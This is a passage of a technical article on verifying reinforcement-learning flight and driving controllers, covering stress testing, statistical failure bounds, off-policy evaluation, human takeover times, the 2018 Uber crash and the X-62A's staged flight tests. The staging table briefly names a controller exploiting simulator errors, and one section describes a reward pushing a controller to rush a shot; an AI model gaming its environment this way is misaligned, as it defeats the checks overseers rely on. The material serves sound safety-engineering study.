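The 18 percent does not estimate how often failures occur, because the researchers chose starting situations that were likely to lead to trouble and the attacking program then picked the pilots' worst moves. In nearly six million random encounters from the same statistical model of air traffic, a later prototype had a near mid-air collision in about one of every 5,700.

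Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) also used the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, where it found more failures, and more probable ones, than their baseline methods did. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that an attacker based on deep reinforcement learning found more probable failures than the tree search that Lee and colleagues used, and found them more efficiently.

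The attacker can also compare two controllers by looking for disturbances that make one fail but not the other. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting situations this way and kept ten runs from each. They found 28 runs in which ACAS Xa failed and its predecessor did not. When they reversed the roles, they found 39 in which only the predecessor failed. An operator could use the same comparison to find where a new policy is worse than the old one, even if it is better overall.

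### Reviewing unusual flights by hand

Both kinds of search need a written definition of failure. A person might recognise a hazard that nobody wrote down, such as the head-on pass in the AlphaDogfight Trials, but only after seeing it. Watching a million simulated flights at two minutes each would take more than 33,000 hours. Watching a random sample of 300 would take ten hours, but the sample would have only a 26 percent chance of including a manoeuvre that occurs on one flight in 1,000.

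Engineers can improve these odds by choosing which flights people watch. They can start with extreme flights, such as those with the smallest margins, the highest loads or the most corrections by the filter. To find novel flights, they can describe each flight by a few numbers, such as its lowest speed, steepest bank and closest approach, and select the flights whose numbers are furthest from those of all the others. They can also group similar flights and show reviewers a few from each group, which avoids filling the review with hundreds of copies of one manoeuvre. Reviewers should see flights from the edge of each group as well as its centre.

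The chosen numbers determine what stands out. A head-on pass will look unusual if the numbers include the distance and angle between the aircraft, but may look ordinary if they include only speed and altitude. A random sample is therefore worth adding, because it doesn't depend on anybody's idea of what matters.

Lee and colleagues grouped their simulated near collisions by hand. In some groups, a pilot manoeuvred aggressively against the system's advice or suddenly dived or climbed towards another aircraft. The researchers considered these cases even rarer in practice than in their model, because the simulator left out the earlier traffic warnings that real pilots receive. In another group, three aircraft received conflicting messages and all followed the same climb rate, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew about this fault and were working on it. Expert review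 helped to separate faults that needed repair from risks the developers might accept.

Little direct evidence seems to exist on how often reviewers make such judgements correctly for learned policies. The indirect evidence is mixed. Experts on ACAS Xu could tell that many violations were acceptable, but van Hamersveld and colleagues never worked out why their drone swung its rudder. In the Atari experiments, wrong labels among the stored frames contributed to the Blocker's failures. An operator can measure reviewers' accuracy by mixing flights with known faults into the batch, but this tests only the kinds of fault the operator thought to include, and reviewers may find an unfamiliar manoeuvre harder to judge.

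### How much a run of clean tests is worth

Suppose each flight has the same probability $p$ of failure, and no flight affects another. The probability that $n$ flights are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were higher than $3/n$, the chance of seeing $n$ clean flights would be less than 5 percent. Statisticians call $3/n$ a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate.

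A controller that passes 100 test points without a failure could still have a failure rate of 3 percent. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that most studies of robot policies report 20 to 40 real-world trials. A policy that completes 30 trials without a failure could still fail on almost one attempt in ten.

A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so showing a failure rate below 3 percent would take 158 trials instead of 100. If engineers change the policy to repair the fault, they have to restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different policy.

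An operator needs about three million failure-free hours to bound the failure rate at one per million hours. One aircraft flying day and night would take 342 years to accumulate them, and a fleet of 100 would take about three and a half years. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that traditional verification of autonomous control may require hundreds of billions of hours.

### When trials are not independent

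The formula applies to independent trials, and a test programme often contains fewer of these than its total number of trials. Ten flights on one calm afternoon share the same weather, aircraft and sensor calibration, so they provide little evidence about how the controller behaves in strong winds or with a badly calibrated sensor. Splitting one flight into a thousand short segments doesn't create a thousand independent trials either, since a policy that starts a flight well will probably still be in familiar conditions a second later.

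Simulated trials can also be near-repeats of one another. The 1,152 J-turn trials covered every combination of six parameters, but the time of day and the length of the recording after the manoeuvre had almost no effect on the result. The trials therefore tested only 192 meaningfully different conditions, six times each. If no trial had failed, the formula would have given a bound of 0.26 percent for 1,152 trials but 1.6 percent for 192.

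Even the second figure would be valid only if the test conditions were drawn at random from those the machine will meet. Chandra Shekar and colleagues chose their conditions to expose weaknesses, and only 16.9 percent of their trials were acceptable, compared with the 90.11 percent that earlier work had reported under development conditions. The drop shows the danger of testing a policy only under the conditions its designers tuned it for. It doesn't predict how often the manoeuvre would fail on the road, partly because the researchers also varied the speed and angle at which the controller switched between phases, so some of the failures came from altering the controller rather than the conditions.

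### Weighting simulations of rare events

Importance sampling reduces the number of simulations needed to estimate a small failure rate. Engineers make dangerous disturbances more common in the simulator and then correct for having done so. If $p(x_i)$ is the real probability of the disturbances in run $i$, and $q(x_i)$ is their probability in the altered simulator, the estimated failure rate is

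$$\hat p_{\text{fail}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is one for a failure and zero otherwise.

In a hypothetical dive, an aircraft breaks its altitude floor only if gusts hit it in three successive seconds. If a gust has a 1 percent chance of occurring in each second, the failure rate is $0.01^3$, or one in a million. In simulation, engineers raise the chance of a gust to 50 percent, so one dive in eight fails. To correct for this, they count each failure as $(0.01/0.5)^3=0.000008$ of a failure, and one-eighth of this is one in a million. With 1,000 simulated dives, the estimate would typically be off by about 8 percent. Ordinary simulation would need roughly 140 million dives to be as precise.

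This precision depends on knowing how common the gusts are. If the true chance is 2 percent instead of 1, the failure rate is eight times higher. If half of all gusts are followed by another, as might happen in a storm, the rate is one in 400. Running more simulations would not reveal either mistake.

The estimate also leaves out failures that the altered simulator rarely or never produces. Engineers can use adaptive stress testing to decide which disturbances to make more common, but if the search misses a type of failure, the estimate may miss it too. Badithela and colleagues mention earlier work that used importance sampling to assess a self-driving policy. They warn that guarantees obtained this way can be biased because the real range of conditions is hard to model.

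### Correcting for the simulator

The simulation gap limits all the simulated evidence described so far. Tests that reuse the training simulator repeat its errors. A falsifier can't find a collision that the simulator can't produce, a reviewer may watch a flight that could not happen in reality, and a million clean runs bound the failure rate of the simulated machine only. Wang and colleagues add that the value of evidence from a learned simulator depends on how independent the model is of the system under test and how well it covers the relevant operating conditions.

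Comparisons with a real machine can show which simulated measurements to trust. Chandra Shekar and colleagues had a real car perform two J-turns at low speed. It turned 179 and 171 degrees, close to the average of 182 degrees in acceptable simulated trials. But the simulated car experienced sideways accelerations of up to about 4.9 g, more than any tyre can produce on asphalt, and its body rolled only about a tenth as far as the real car's. The simulator may therefore be useful for predicting whether the car completes the turn, but not whether it rolls over, and two runs are too few to be sure that it can predict even whether the car completes the turn.

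Badithela and colleagues use real trials to correct a simulated average. They repeat each real trial in the simulator under matching conditions and add the average difference to the result of a much larger set of simulations:

$$\text{estimate}=\text{simulated average}+\text{average of (real result} - \text{matching simulated result)}$$

For example, a robot might succeed in 90 percent of several thousand simulated runs. In 50 matched trials, it succeeds 46 times in simulation but only 40 times in reality, a gap of 12 percentage points. Subtracting this gap from 90 percent gives a corrected estimate of 78 percent. The researchers also calculate a confidence interval, which is valid if the test conditions are independent draws from the range of interest. In experiments with robot arms, the method needed 20 to 25 percent fewer real trials to reach similarly tight bounds. If the simulator predicts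 real results too poorly, the method can fail to reduce the number of real trials at all.

The correction works for average performance but does little for rare failures. If all 50 matched trials finish without a failure in both reality and simulation, the correction is zero, but the real machine could still fail on up to 6 percent of attempts in a way the simulator never reproduces.

### Judging a new policy from old flights

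An operator who already has records of real flights can try to avoid the simulation gap altogether. Off-policy evaluation uses data recorded under an old policy to estimate how well a new one would perform. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, weight the result $R$ of each recorded flight by how much likelier its commands would have been under the new policy:

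$$\hat R = R\,\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that a policy chooses command $a_t$ in state $s_t$. If the old policy turns left 20 percent of the time in a given state and the new one does so 60 percent of the time, a recorded left turn counts three times. A recorded right turn counts half because the new policy is half as likely to turn right.

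The weights can become very large on long flights. At 50 commands a second, ten seconds of flight contains 500 commands. If the new policy is 2 percent more likely to choose each of them, the weight is about 20,000. A few flights can then dominate the average. *An Orthogonal Learner for Individualized Outcomes in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls this the "curse of horizon" because the error grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

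Thomas and colleagues tested their method on a standard exercise in which a simulated car must climb a hill. Results ranged from zero to one, and the weighted average over 100,000 attempts was 0.191. A standard formula gave a 95 percent lower bound of about −5.8 million, which is useless for a number that can't be negative. The bound was so low because the formula depends on the largest possible weighted result, which was over two billion, although the largest one observed was 316. The researchers therefore capped the weighted results before calculating the bound, which raised it to 0.154. This bound is still valid because capping can only lower the average.

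Such a bound can help decide whether to release a policy. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), by the same researchers, lets the operator choose a minimum performance and an acceptable probability of error, such as 5 percent. Its algorithm uses a fifth of the recorded data to select one candidate policy and the rest to test it. It returns the policy only if the lower bound on its performance reaches the minimum, and otherwise reports "No Solution Found".

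The separate test data matter because a poor policy can pass by luck. If engineers tested 20 inadequate policies independently, each with a 5 percent chance of passing, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one passed. The guarantee also depends on the machine and its surroundings staying the same after the recording, so worn parts or a new season can make the guarantee unreliable.

Because an average can hide occasional crashes, *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) argues that high-risk uses also need a bound on how much results vary. An operator concerned only with violations could score each violation-free flight as one and every other flight as zero. The average is then the share of violation-free flights.

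No scoring rule can provide data about a manoeuvre the old policy never tried. Suppose the new policy flies a head-on pass on 20 percent of flights, crashes on 5 percent of those, and never crashes otherwise. Its true crash rate is 1 percent. If the old policy never flew head-on, the records contain no such crash, and the estimated crash rate is zero. Scoring clean flights instead puts the share of flights without a crash at 80 percent, when the true figure is 99 percent, because the missing head-on flights count as zero. Thomas and colleagues show that their lower bound remains valid in such cases, so the operator avoids false confidence but still learns nothing about the head-on pass.

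To fill the gap, the old policy would have had to try every command with some probability, as *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) points out. On an aircraft, that would mean issuing dangerous commands at random. Many frozen policies always give the same command for the same observation, so their records contain no alternatives. The paper instead assumes that results change smoothly from one situation to the next, and calculates a range of possible values for what the data don't cover. This assumption is risky near the edge of the safe envelope, where pulling up slightly later can cause a crash.

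Researchers also disagree about how to measure whether old data cover a new policy well enough. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes the right measure as unclear even for methods that use simple linear estimates, and proposes its own. Data are also often scarce, and *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) concluded that the method of Thomas and colleagues needed too much data for fields such as robotics.

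Engineers can still use old records to find commands that the records don't cover. They can give the new policy the recorded observations and note where it requests a command unlike any the old policy issued in similar situations. A policy that differs only slightly from the old one will produce few such cases, and off-policy evaluation may be informative. If there are many, the operator needs to test those commands before relying on the off-policy estimate.

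## Handing control to a human supervisor

A policy that has completed 100 test flights without a failure may still fail on up to 3 percent of flights, so operators usually keep a supervisor on board who can take over. In the X-62A the supervisor is the safety pilot, and in a self-driving test car it is an employee in the driver's seat. Supervisors can prevent an accident only if they notice the danger and have enough time to act.

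### One takeover from start to finish

In the earlier example, an aircraft descending at 60 m/s needed 150 m to stop its descent. It began to pull up half a second after a filter intervened. If a monitor instead sounds an alarm and the safety pilot has to fly the recovery, the assumed delays in this table add up to two seconds.

| Stage | What happens | Time | Height lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The monitor calculates that the aircraft must pull up | 0.1 s | 6 m |
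| Alert | A tone sounds in the pilot's headset | 0.1 s | 6 m |
| Recognition | The pilot checks the instruments and understands the danger | 0.8 s | 48 m |
| Decision | The pilot decides to disconnect the policy and pull up | 0.5 s | 30 m |
| Control input | The pilot does both, and the aircraft begins to respond | 0.5 s | 30 m |
| Recovery | The aircraft pulls up at 15 m/s² until it stops descending | 4 s | 120 m |

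The height needed rises from 150 m to

$$v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2a}=60\times2+120=240\ \text{m}$$

At a descent rate of 120 m/s, the height needed to recover rises from 540 m to 720 m. Both figures assume a steady descent until the pilot acts, but the policy still controls the aircraft during the two-second delay. If the policy accelerates the aircraft downwards at 5 m/s² from an initial 60 m/s, recovery takes about 293 m, so an alarm set for 240 m comes too late.

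### Manoeuvres that leave no time for a person

The time left to begin a recovery is the spare height divided by the descent rate. For an aircraft at height $z$ above the floor,

$$t_{\text{left}}=\frac{z-v^2/2a}{v}$$

At 200 m and 60 m/s, this gives 1.3 seconds, which is enough time for a filter that needs half a second to prevent a violation, but not for a pilot who needs two seconds.

The head-on pass from the AlphaDogfight Trials leaves even less time. If two aircraft close from 3,000 to 500 feet in three seconds, they cover the last 500 feet in 0.6 seconds at that rate. An alarm that sounds when they enter the 500-foot bubble therefore comes too late for a person to act. A violent pull can also make the pilot lose consciousness, as the F-16 student did at nearly 9 g. Automatic limits have to prevent such manoeuvres.

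Operators can sometimes set limits that give people more time to take over. In Have Leash, for example, the wingman should close at less than 10 feet per second when it is near its leader. At a distance of 100 feet, that leaves more than ten seconds before contact, compared with two seconds at 50 feet per second.

### How long people take

Most measurements come from cars that drive themselves until they signal the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject and defines takeover time as the interval between the signal and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. It cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases, which found an average of 2.72 seconds, with the means of individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Records of 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers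 gave an average of 1.14 seconds. Part of the difference may be because manufacturers' test drivers are paid to watch the road.

Takeover times are skewed because a minority of drivers take much longer than average. An operator who plans for the mean of 2.72 seconds would reserve 283 m for the descending aircraft, but a pilot who takes five seconds needs 420 m. Takeover times also vary with traffic and the type of request. In one experiment covered by the review, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. In another, drivers watching a video responded in 2.42 seconds to a visual request and in 1.88 seconds when the request also included a vibration.

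Drivers can take over quickly and still respond badly. Liang and colleagues report that drivers with too little time tend to overreact, while those who get a request very early may dismiss it as a false alarm. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that mental load and understanding of the situation also affect how well people take over. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers who were more aware of the situation redirected their eyes and switched modes sooner. How soon they first acted deliberately depended mainly on their spare mental capacity, and their awareness explained little beyond that. A supervisor who is watching closely may therefore still need time to work out how to respond to an unfamiliar manoeuvre.

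People probably perform better in experiments of this kind than they would in service. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), participants did a memory task in a driving simulator while the car drove at 100 km/h. The request to take over came when the car was seven seconds from a collision. Each participant took over nine times, always 30 to 60 seconds after the automated driving began. They soon knew that a request would come within a minute, though not exactly when, whereas a supervisor of a good policy may wait weeks for one.

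### The X-62A's safety trips

When the X-62A approaches one of its more than 200 limits, its safety trips disconnect the policy without waiting for the pilot to understand what is wrong. The system, which dates from the late 1990s according to The Air Current, also stabilises the aircraft before handing it to the safety pilot. This handover is more abrupt than the gradual sharing of control in Guardrails, but it stops an unsafe policy from flying the aircraft while the pilot reacts.

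Hobbs and colleagues list variables that such a system may monitor, including airspeed, load factor, roll rate, angle of attack, and the position and speed of the control surfaces. The limits are tighter than the F-16's own flight envelope, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover. Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* adds that the aircraft's original safety systems remain unmodified.

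Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, was a safety pilot in DARPA's dogfight programme. He told The Air Current that the experience is disconcerting and that a pilot almost has to take a breath after a trip, because "things still look like they're going bad initially, but then they slowly get better". A pilot who grabbed the stick at that moment might disturb a recovery that was already working, so a safety pilot presumably also needs to know when to wait.

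Gray also said that all these flight tests had been "low risk", a flight-testing term for a test that adds no more risk than flying an F-16 normally. He said this was because the trips protect the aircraft very well even when the software is completely unproven. The school's commandant, Colonel James Valpiani, similarly says in Airman Magazine's *The AI Test Force* that the system's boundaries keep the aircraft and its safety crew from ever really being at risk.

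Both men work for the school that runs the flights, but their reasoning is sound for any danger the trips can measure. It is weaker for collisions, because the trips in the Have Leash design monitor only the aircraft's own state, so a wingman could fly smoothly into its leader without setting one off. The filter and the safety pilot have to prevent that, and the pilot also has to watch for jet wash.

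Hobbs and colleagues call the safety pilot the last line of safety, but they also treat pilots as a possible source of hazards. A pilot may be overloaded, disoriented, unconscious or distracted by the policy's behaviour. The policy's manoeuvre can cause any of these conditions, so the policy and the pilot can fail together.

### Warning a test pilot a quarter of a second ahead

Feldman and colleagues designed the monitor from their rudder simulations to tell a test pilot to abandon a manoeuvre before the aircraft becomes unsafe. It works in three steps:

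1. It takes the last three readings, spaced 0.05 seconds apart, of six quantities such as roll rate and sideways acceleration. A linear formula uses them to predict the same quantities 0.25 seconds ahead.
2. It compares the prediction with examples from simulated flights. The score is the squared distance to the nearest unsafe example minus the squared distance to the nearest safe one, so a low score means danger.
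3. It sounds the alarm if the score is at or below a threshold.

A statistical method called conformal prediction sets the threshold. The researchers simulated aircraft with randomly varied properties until they had 50 unsafe flights, then scored each against the other examples. Suppose an operator is willing to miss 10 percent of unsafe flights. With the 50 scores ranked from lowest to highest, the threshold is the score in position

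$$k=\lceil(50+1)\times(1-0.10)\rceil=46$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If the next unsafe flight comes from the same range of aircraft and conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the new ranking. The chance that it triggers the alarm is therefore at least 46 in 51, or about 90 percent.

Feldman and colleagues built ten monitors, each from a separate set of 50 unsafe flights, and tested them on 500 simulated flights. The share of unsafe flights that the monitors missed stayed below the chosen limit. They also report that the method was good at leaving safe flights undisturbed, whichever limit they chose. They describe the work as a proof of concept because it covered one manoeuvre and used a simple aircraft model.

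The guarantee limits missed warnings only on average, so a monitor built from an unlucky set of examples may miss more than 10 percent of unsafe flights. It does not limit false alarms, since a monitor that sounded on every flight would still meet it.

The pilot may also be unable to respond in time. Expert drone pilots take about 0.22 seconds to react to something they see, which would leave 0.03 seconds of the 0.25-second warning to move the controls. A two-second warning is impossible in this test because the whole rudder manoeuvre lasts two seconds. The monitor therefore seems better suited to triggering an automatic disconnection than to alerting a person. Feldman and colleagues suggest adding a model of how the pilot reacts.

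### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one manoeuvre in 1,000 is unsafe. A monitor detects 99 percent of unsafe manoeuvres and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of safe ones. Out of 100,000 manoeuvres, 100 are unsafe and 99 of them trigger the alarm. The other 99,900 are safe, but 999 of them trigger it too. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{99}{99+999}\approx9\%$$

A monitor that caught every unsafe manoeuvre would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 9.1 percent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would raise it to about 50 percent. An operator could also require two monitors to agree. If their mistakes were independent, about 91 percent of joint alarms would be real, but the pair would miss two unsafe manoeuvres in 100 instead of one. Requiring agreement would help less if the monitors shared a sensor, because they would often give the same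 false alarm.

A supervisor who knows that ten alarms in eleven are false has good reason to check before acting. The descending aircraft loses another 60 m during one second of checking. Uber's engineers were similarly concerned about false alarms in a self-driving car and programmed a one-second delay into the car's own response.

### The 2018 Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The modified Volvo was driving itself, with one supervisor in the driver's seat. The case is unusually well documented evidence of how a human backup can fail, although reinforcement learning was not the central issue. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving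 System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Time before impact | Software | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | Changes the classification repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 s | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Still looking down |
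| 1.2 s | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 s later |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and starts to plan a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Disengages as she takes over | Takes the steering wheel |

The software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had also programmed it to delay its response whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s². The delay gave the software time to confirm the hazard and the supervisor time to take over, and it prevented violent braking for false alarms. But no alert sounded when the delay began, and the supervisor, on whom the design relied in such an emergency, got 0.2 seconds of warning. Earlier in the trip, the supervisor had taken three seconds to take control after an alert that the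 software was disengaging.

The investigators found that the car's supervisor was streaming a television show and had looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. They estimated that an attentive supervisor would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its supervisors among the contributing causes.

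Uber had also removed other safeguards. It had stopped using a second supervisor about five months earlier, and it rarely reviewed the video of supervisors. It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path, the braking system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's simulations assumed ideal sensors, but in an independent track test the car also either avoided a dummy or slowed substantially.

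Visual Expert, a human-factors website, objects to the finding of probable cause. The NTSB accepts that people are very poor at monitoring automation, so its decision to put the main blame on a person for monitoring badly is surprising. The finding is defensible as an account of that night, since the supervisor chose to watch a show and company rules prohibited phone use. But for an operator planning the next test, it matters more that such lapses are predictable. The NTSB calls the problem automation complacency and cites research showing that people become worse at detecting failures as failures become rarer. This supervisor had completed the route 73 times in automated mode.

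### Is a supervisor who rarely intervenes still useful?

Research on complacency suggests that improving a policy may make its supervisor worse at catching its failures. Suppose a policy fails on one flight in 1,000 and the supervisor misses 10 percent of failures, so there is one accident in 10,000 flights. If retraining reduces failures to one in 10,000 flights, but the supervisor becomes complacent and misses half of them, the accident rate only halves, to one in 20,000.

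The new policy still lowers the accident rate, but by a factor of two instead of ten. Even if the supervisor missed every failure, the rate would be no higher than before. The greater danger is that the operator still assumes a miss rate of 10 percent, expects one accident in 100,000 flights, and removes other protection that seems unnecessary.

The best reason to keep a human supervisor is that people can notice hazards nobody specified in advance. On the Guardrails flights, for example, a pilot could see the airspeed falling, although the filter had no speed limit to enforce. In Have Leash, the pilots take over if another aircraft comes too close or if conditions depart from the plan. It is sensible to have filters and trips handle fast, measurable dangers and people handle slower or unforeseen ones.

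A supervisor who rarely has to take over gets little practice. When Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the X-62A, neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls during several test runs, according to the U.S. Air Force's *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*. Test flights partly make up for this lack of practice. In the Have Leash plan, the crew simulates every scenario beforehand, a test engineer operates the experimental system, and the safety pilot flies the aircraft between test points. The pilot therefore monitors only for short periods and regularly handles the controls. A supervisor in everyday service may have to monitor for longer and handle the controls less often.

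After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. A new camera system alerted supervisors who looked away from the road for several seconds, and reported them to a manager. Uber also kept the Volvo's emergency braking active and gradually eliminated the one-second pause. The NTSB concluded only that the second person and the camera system begin to address the weaknesses in oversight. The camera may miss a supervisor who is looking at the road but not thinking about it.

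Researchers have also tried to measure trust more directly. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes flights in L-29 jet trainers with cockpit sensors that record pilots' physiological responses, which give clues to whether a pilot trusts the software to fight while the pilot manages the wider battle. Such measurements might help identify a supervisor who has become too relaxed, although a pilot may also be calm because they are skilled.

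Liang and colleagues propose adapting the warning to each driver by predicting how long that driver will need and adding a buffer. For an aircraft, the operator could stage failures in a simulator and measure how many a supervisor catches and how long the slowest responses take. If those take four seconds, the 60 m/s descent needs 360 m instead of 240 m, and the operator can move the alarm accordingly. The staged failures should come unannounced during long, uneventful sessions, because a supervisor who expects a failure will respond faster.

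## Approving a new controller in stages

Supervisors and filters can both fail, so operators rarely give a new controller full authority at once. They increase its authority in steps and decide before each step whether the evidence justifies it. This way, many faults appear while the controller can still do little damage.

### The usual stages

Operators divide the process in different ways, but most versions draw on these six stages:

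| Stage | What the controller does | Evidence needed to advance | Event that sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Controls a simulated machine | It meets safety and performance targets in new scenarios, including ones that engineers chose to make it fail | It breaks a limit or exploits an error in the simulator |
| Hardware in the loop | Runs on the machine's real computer, which receives simulated sensor signals | Its commands arrive on time and match the earlier simulation | A command is late, missing or different |
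| Running without authority | Receives live measurements, but its commands only go into a log | Its commands stay within limits, and engineers can explain large differences from the existing controller | It requests a dangerous command |
| Advice | Recommends actions that a person carries out or rejects | The actions work well, and people rarely reject one for safety reasons | It recommends something that would break a limit |
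| Limited authority | Controls the machine for short periods or in easy conditions, under supervision | It completes enough runs without a violation and rarely triggers the filter or trips | It breaks a limit, or a trip or takeover occurs that nobody can explain |
| Wider authority | Controls the machine for longer or in harder conditions | Results continue to match those from earlier stages | Results get worse, or conditions change beyond those tested |

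When a controller fails a test, the stage it returns to depends on the cause. If a command arrives late because the flight computer is slow, engineers can fix the problem and repeat the hardware tests. If the simulator misrepresented the machine, they have to correct the simulator, retrain the policy and start again from the first stage.

*LC-Opt* (2025) proposes a similar path for controllers that cool data centres with liquid, but does not report a completed trial. The researchers would first train a policy in simulation and add logic that stops it from exceeding temperature or power limits. They would then test it with real hardware and run it in a working data centre without letting it control the equipment, which they call "shadow mode". After that, it would control a non-critical part of the building under supervision. The path has no advice stage.

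Shadow mode is safe because the existing controller still runs the machine, but this limits what engineers can learn. Suppose a new controller cools slightly too little and would let the water warm by 0.1 °C every five minutes. In shadow mode, the existing controller keeps the temperature steady, and the log shows only a small disagreement at each step. If the new controller were running the machine, the water could warm by 1.2 °C in an hour.

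In the advice stage, a controller's choices affect the machine only after people approve them. If staff reject five dangerous recommendations out of 1,000, the 995 they carry out may look perfect. The operator therefore also needs a record of the five rejections, which show what the controller might have done alone. A low rejection rate is weak evidence that the controller is safe if staff have stopped checking its recommendations.

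### The X-62A's first flights

A pilot cannot approve 50 commands a second, so the X-62A team could not use an advice stage for individual commands. The team let the software fly the aircraft from the first test, but started with easy tasks. It relied on the aircraft's safety trips and a safety pilot for protection.

The Air Force Research Laboratory reports 12 flights of the X-62 VISTA between 1 and 16 December 2022. Controllers from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which had also run the AlphaDogfight Trials, flew close-range dogfights, and controllers from one of the laboratory's own programmes fought at long range. All the opponents were simulated, so a controller could break a distance limit without hitting another aircraft. *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy And Changing The Face Of Air Power* (2023), by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, reports more than 17 hours of flight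 under AI control.

Four developers supplied the dogfighting controllers: EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. DARPA reported that the team tested them with various starting conditions and simulated opponents, and found no major problems but some differences from the simulations. DARPA did not publicly say what those differences were.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the software consistently beat human pilots in simulation, where no rule stopped it from overloading the airframe. Engineers added structural limits before the live flights. The earlier wins were poor evidence for the revised controllers, because some may have depended on turns that would damage a real F-16. The safety trips could have interrupted such turns in flight, but each trip would have ended the test.

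Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes the company's requirements for its controllers, which went through simulation and hardware tests before supervised flight. The company expected them to win more than 90 percent of fights they began with an advantage and to lose fewer than 10 percent of those they began on the defensive. It also measured how smoothly they flew and how heavily they loaded the aircraft.

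In flight, the crew had to stop a fight if the aircraft went below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. Both figures are double those in the Air Force's ordinary training rules. Shield AI writes that it aimed for "near-zero" safety violations but does not say how many occurred.

In the first flights, pilots found that the controller closed in too aggressively for a gun shot, a fault that the company's targets for wins and losses had not prevented. They suggested limiting its closing speed according to distance. Such a rule might allow 300 feet per second at 3,000 feet but only 100 feet per second at 1,000 feet. Shield AI's engineers added a constraint of this kind to training, and the company claims that safety and precision improved immediately. It gives no measurements, but the account is believable because rewarding a controller for winning can encourage it to rush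 towards a shot.

### From defence to head-on passes

The dogfights against human pilots took place over a couple of weeks in September 2023. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the X-62A flew defensive manoeuvres first, then offensive set-ups, in which the two aircraft approached each other nose to nose.

Testing defence before attack makes sense because when the X-62A defends, the human opponent is usually behind it, can see it and can control the distance between the aircraft. Much of that control passes to the software when the X-62A attacks, so the team could first check how the policy behaved near another aircraft before letting it control that distance.

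Kohler writes that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined speed, on a collision course they would have met 1.1 seconds later. The pilot in the earlier takeover example needed two seconds to begin a recovery. A safety pilot who waited until 2,000 feet to react to a dangerous turn might have been too late, so the earlier checks and the crews' agreed distance limits were very important.

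Kohler counts 21 flights from the first installation to the dogfights, whereas Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 before the dogfights. Both accounts indicate that the team had substantial flight experience before it faced a human opponent, though not all of it was with the same software. Kohler reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 flights.

### What outsiders can check

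Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, said that the safety pilots never had to take control away from the software during the preparatory flights, and Kohler reports that no pilot used the safety switch during the dogfights. These statements are reassuring about the pilots' decisions, but they do not show that the automatic safety trips never fired, because a trip disconnects the software without anyone touching a switch.

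Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* cites a DARPA video for the broader claim that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. That claim could also be true even if a trip occurred, because the trips are set to act before the aircraft reaches the F-16's own limits. Bill Gray's published remarks about the trips do not establish whether one occurred in a dogfight.

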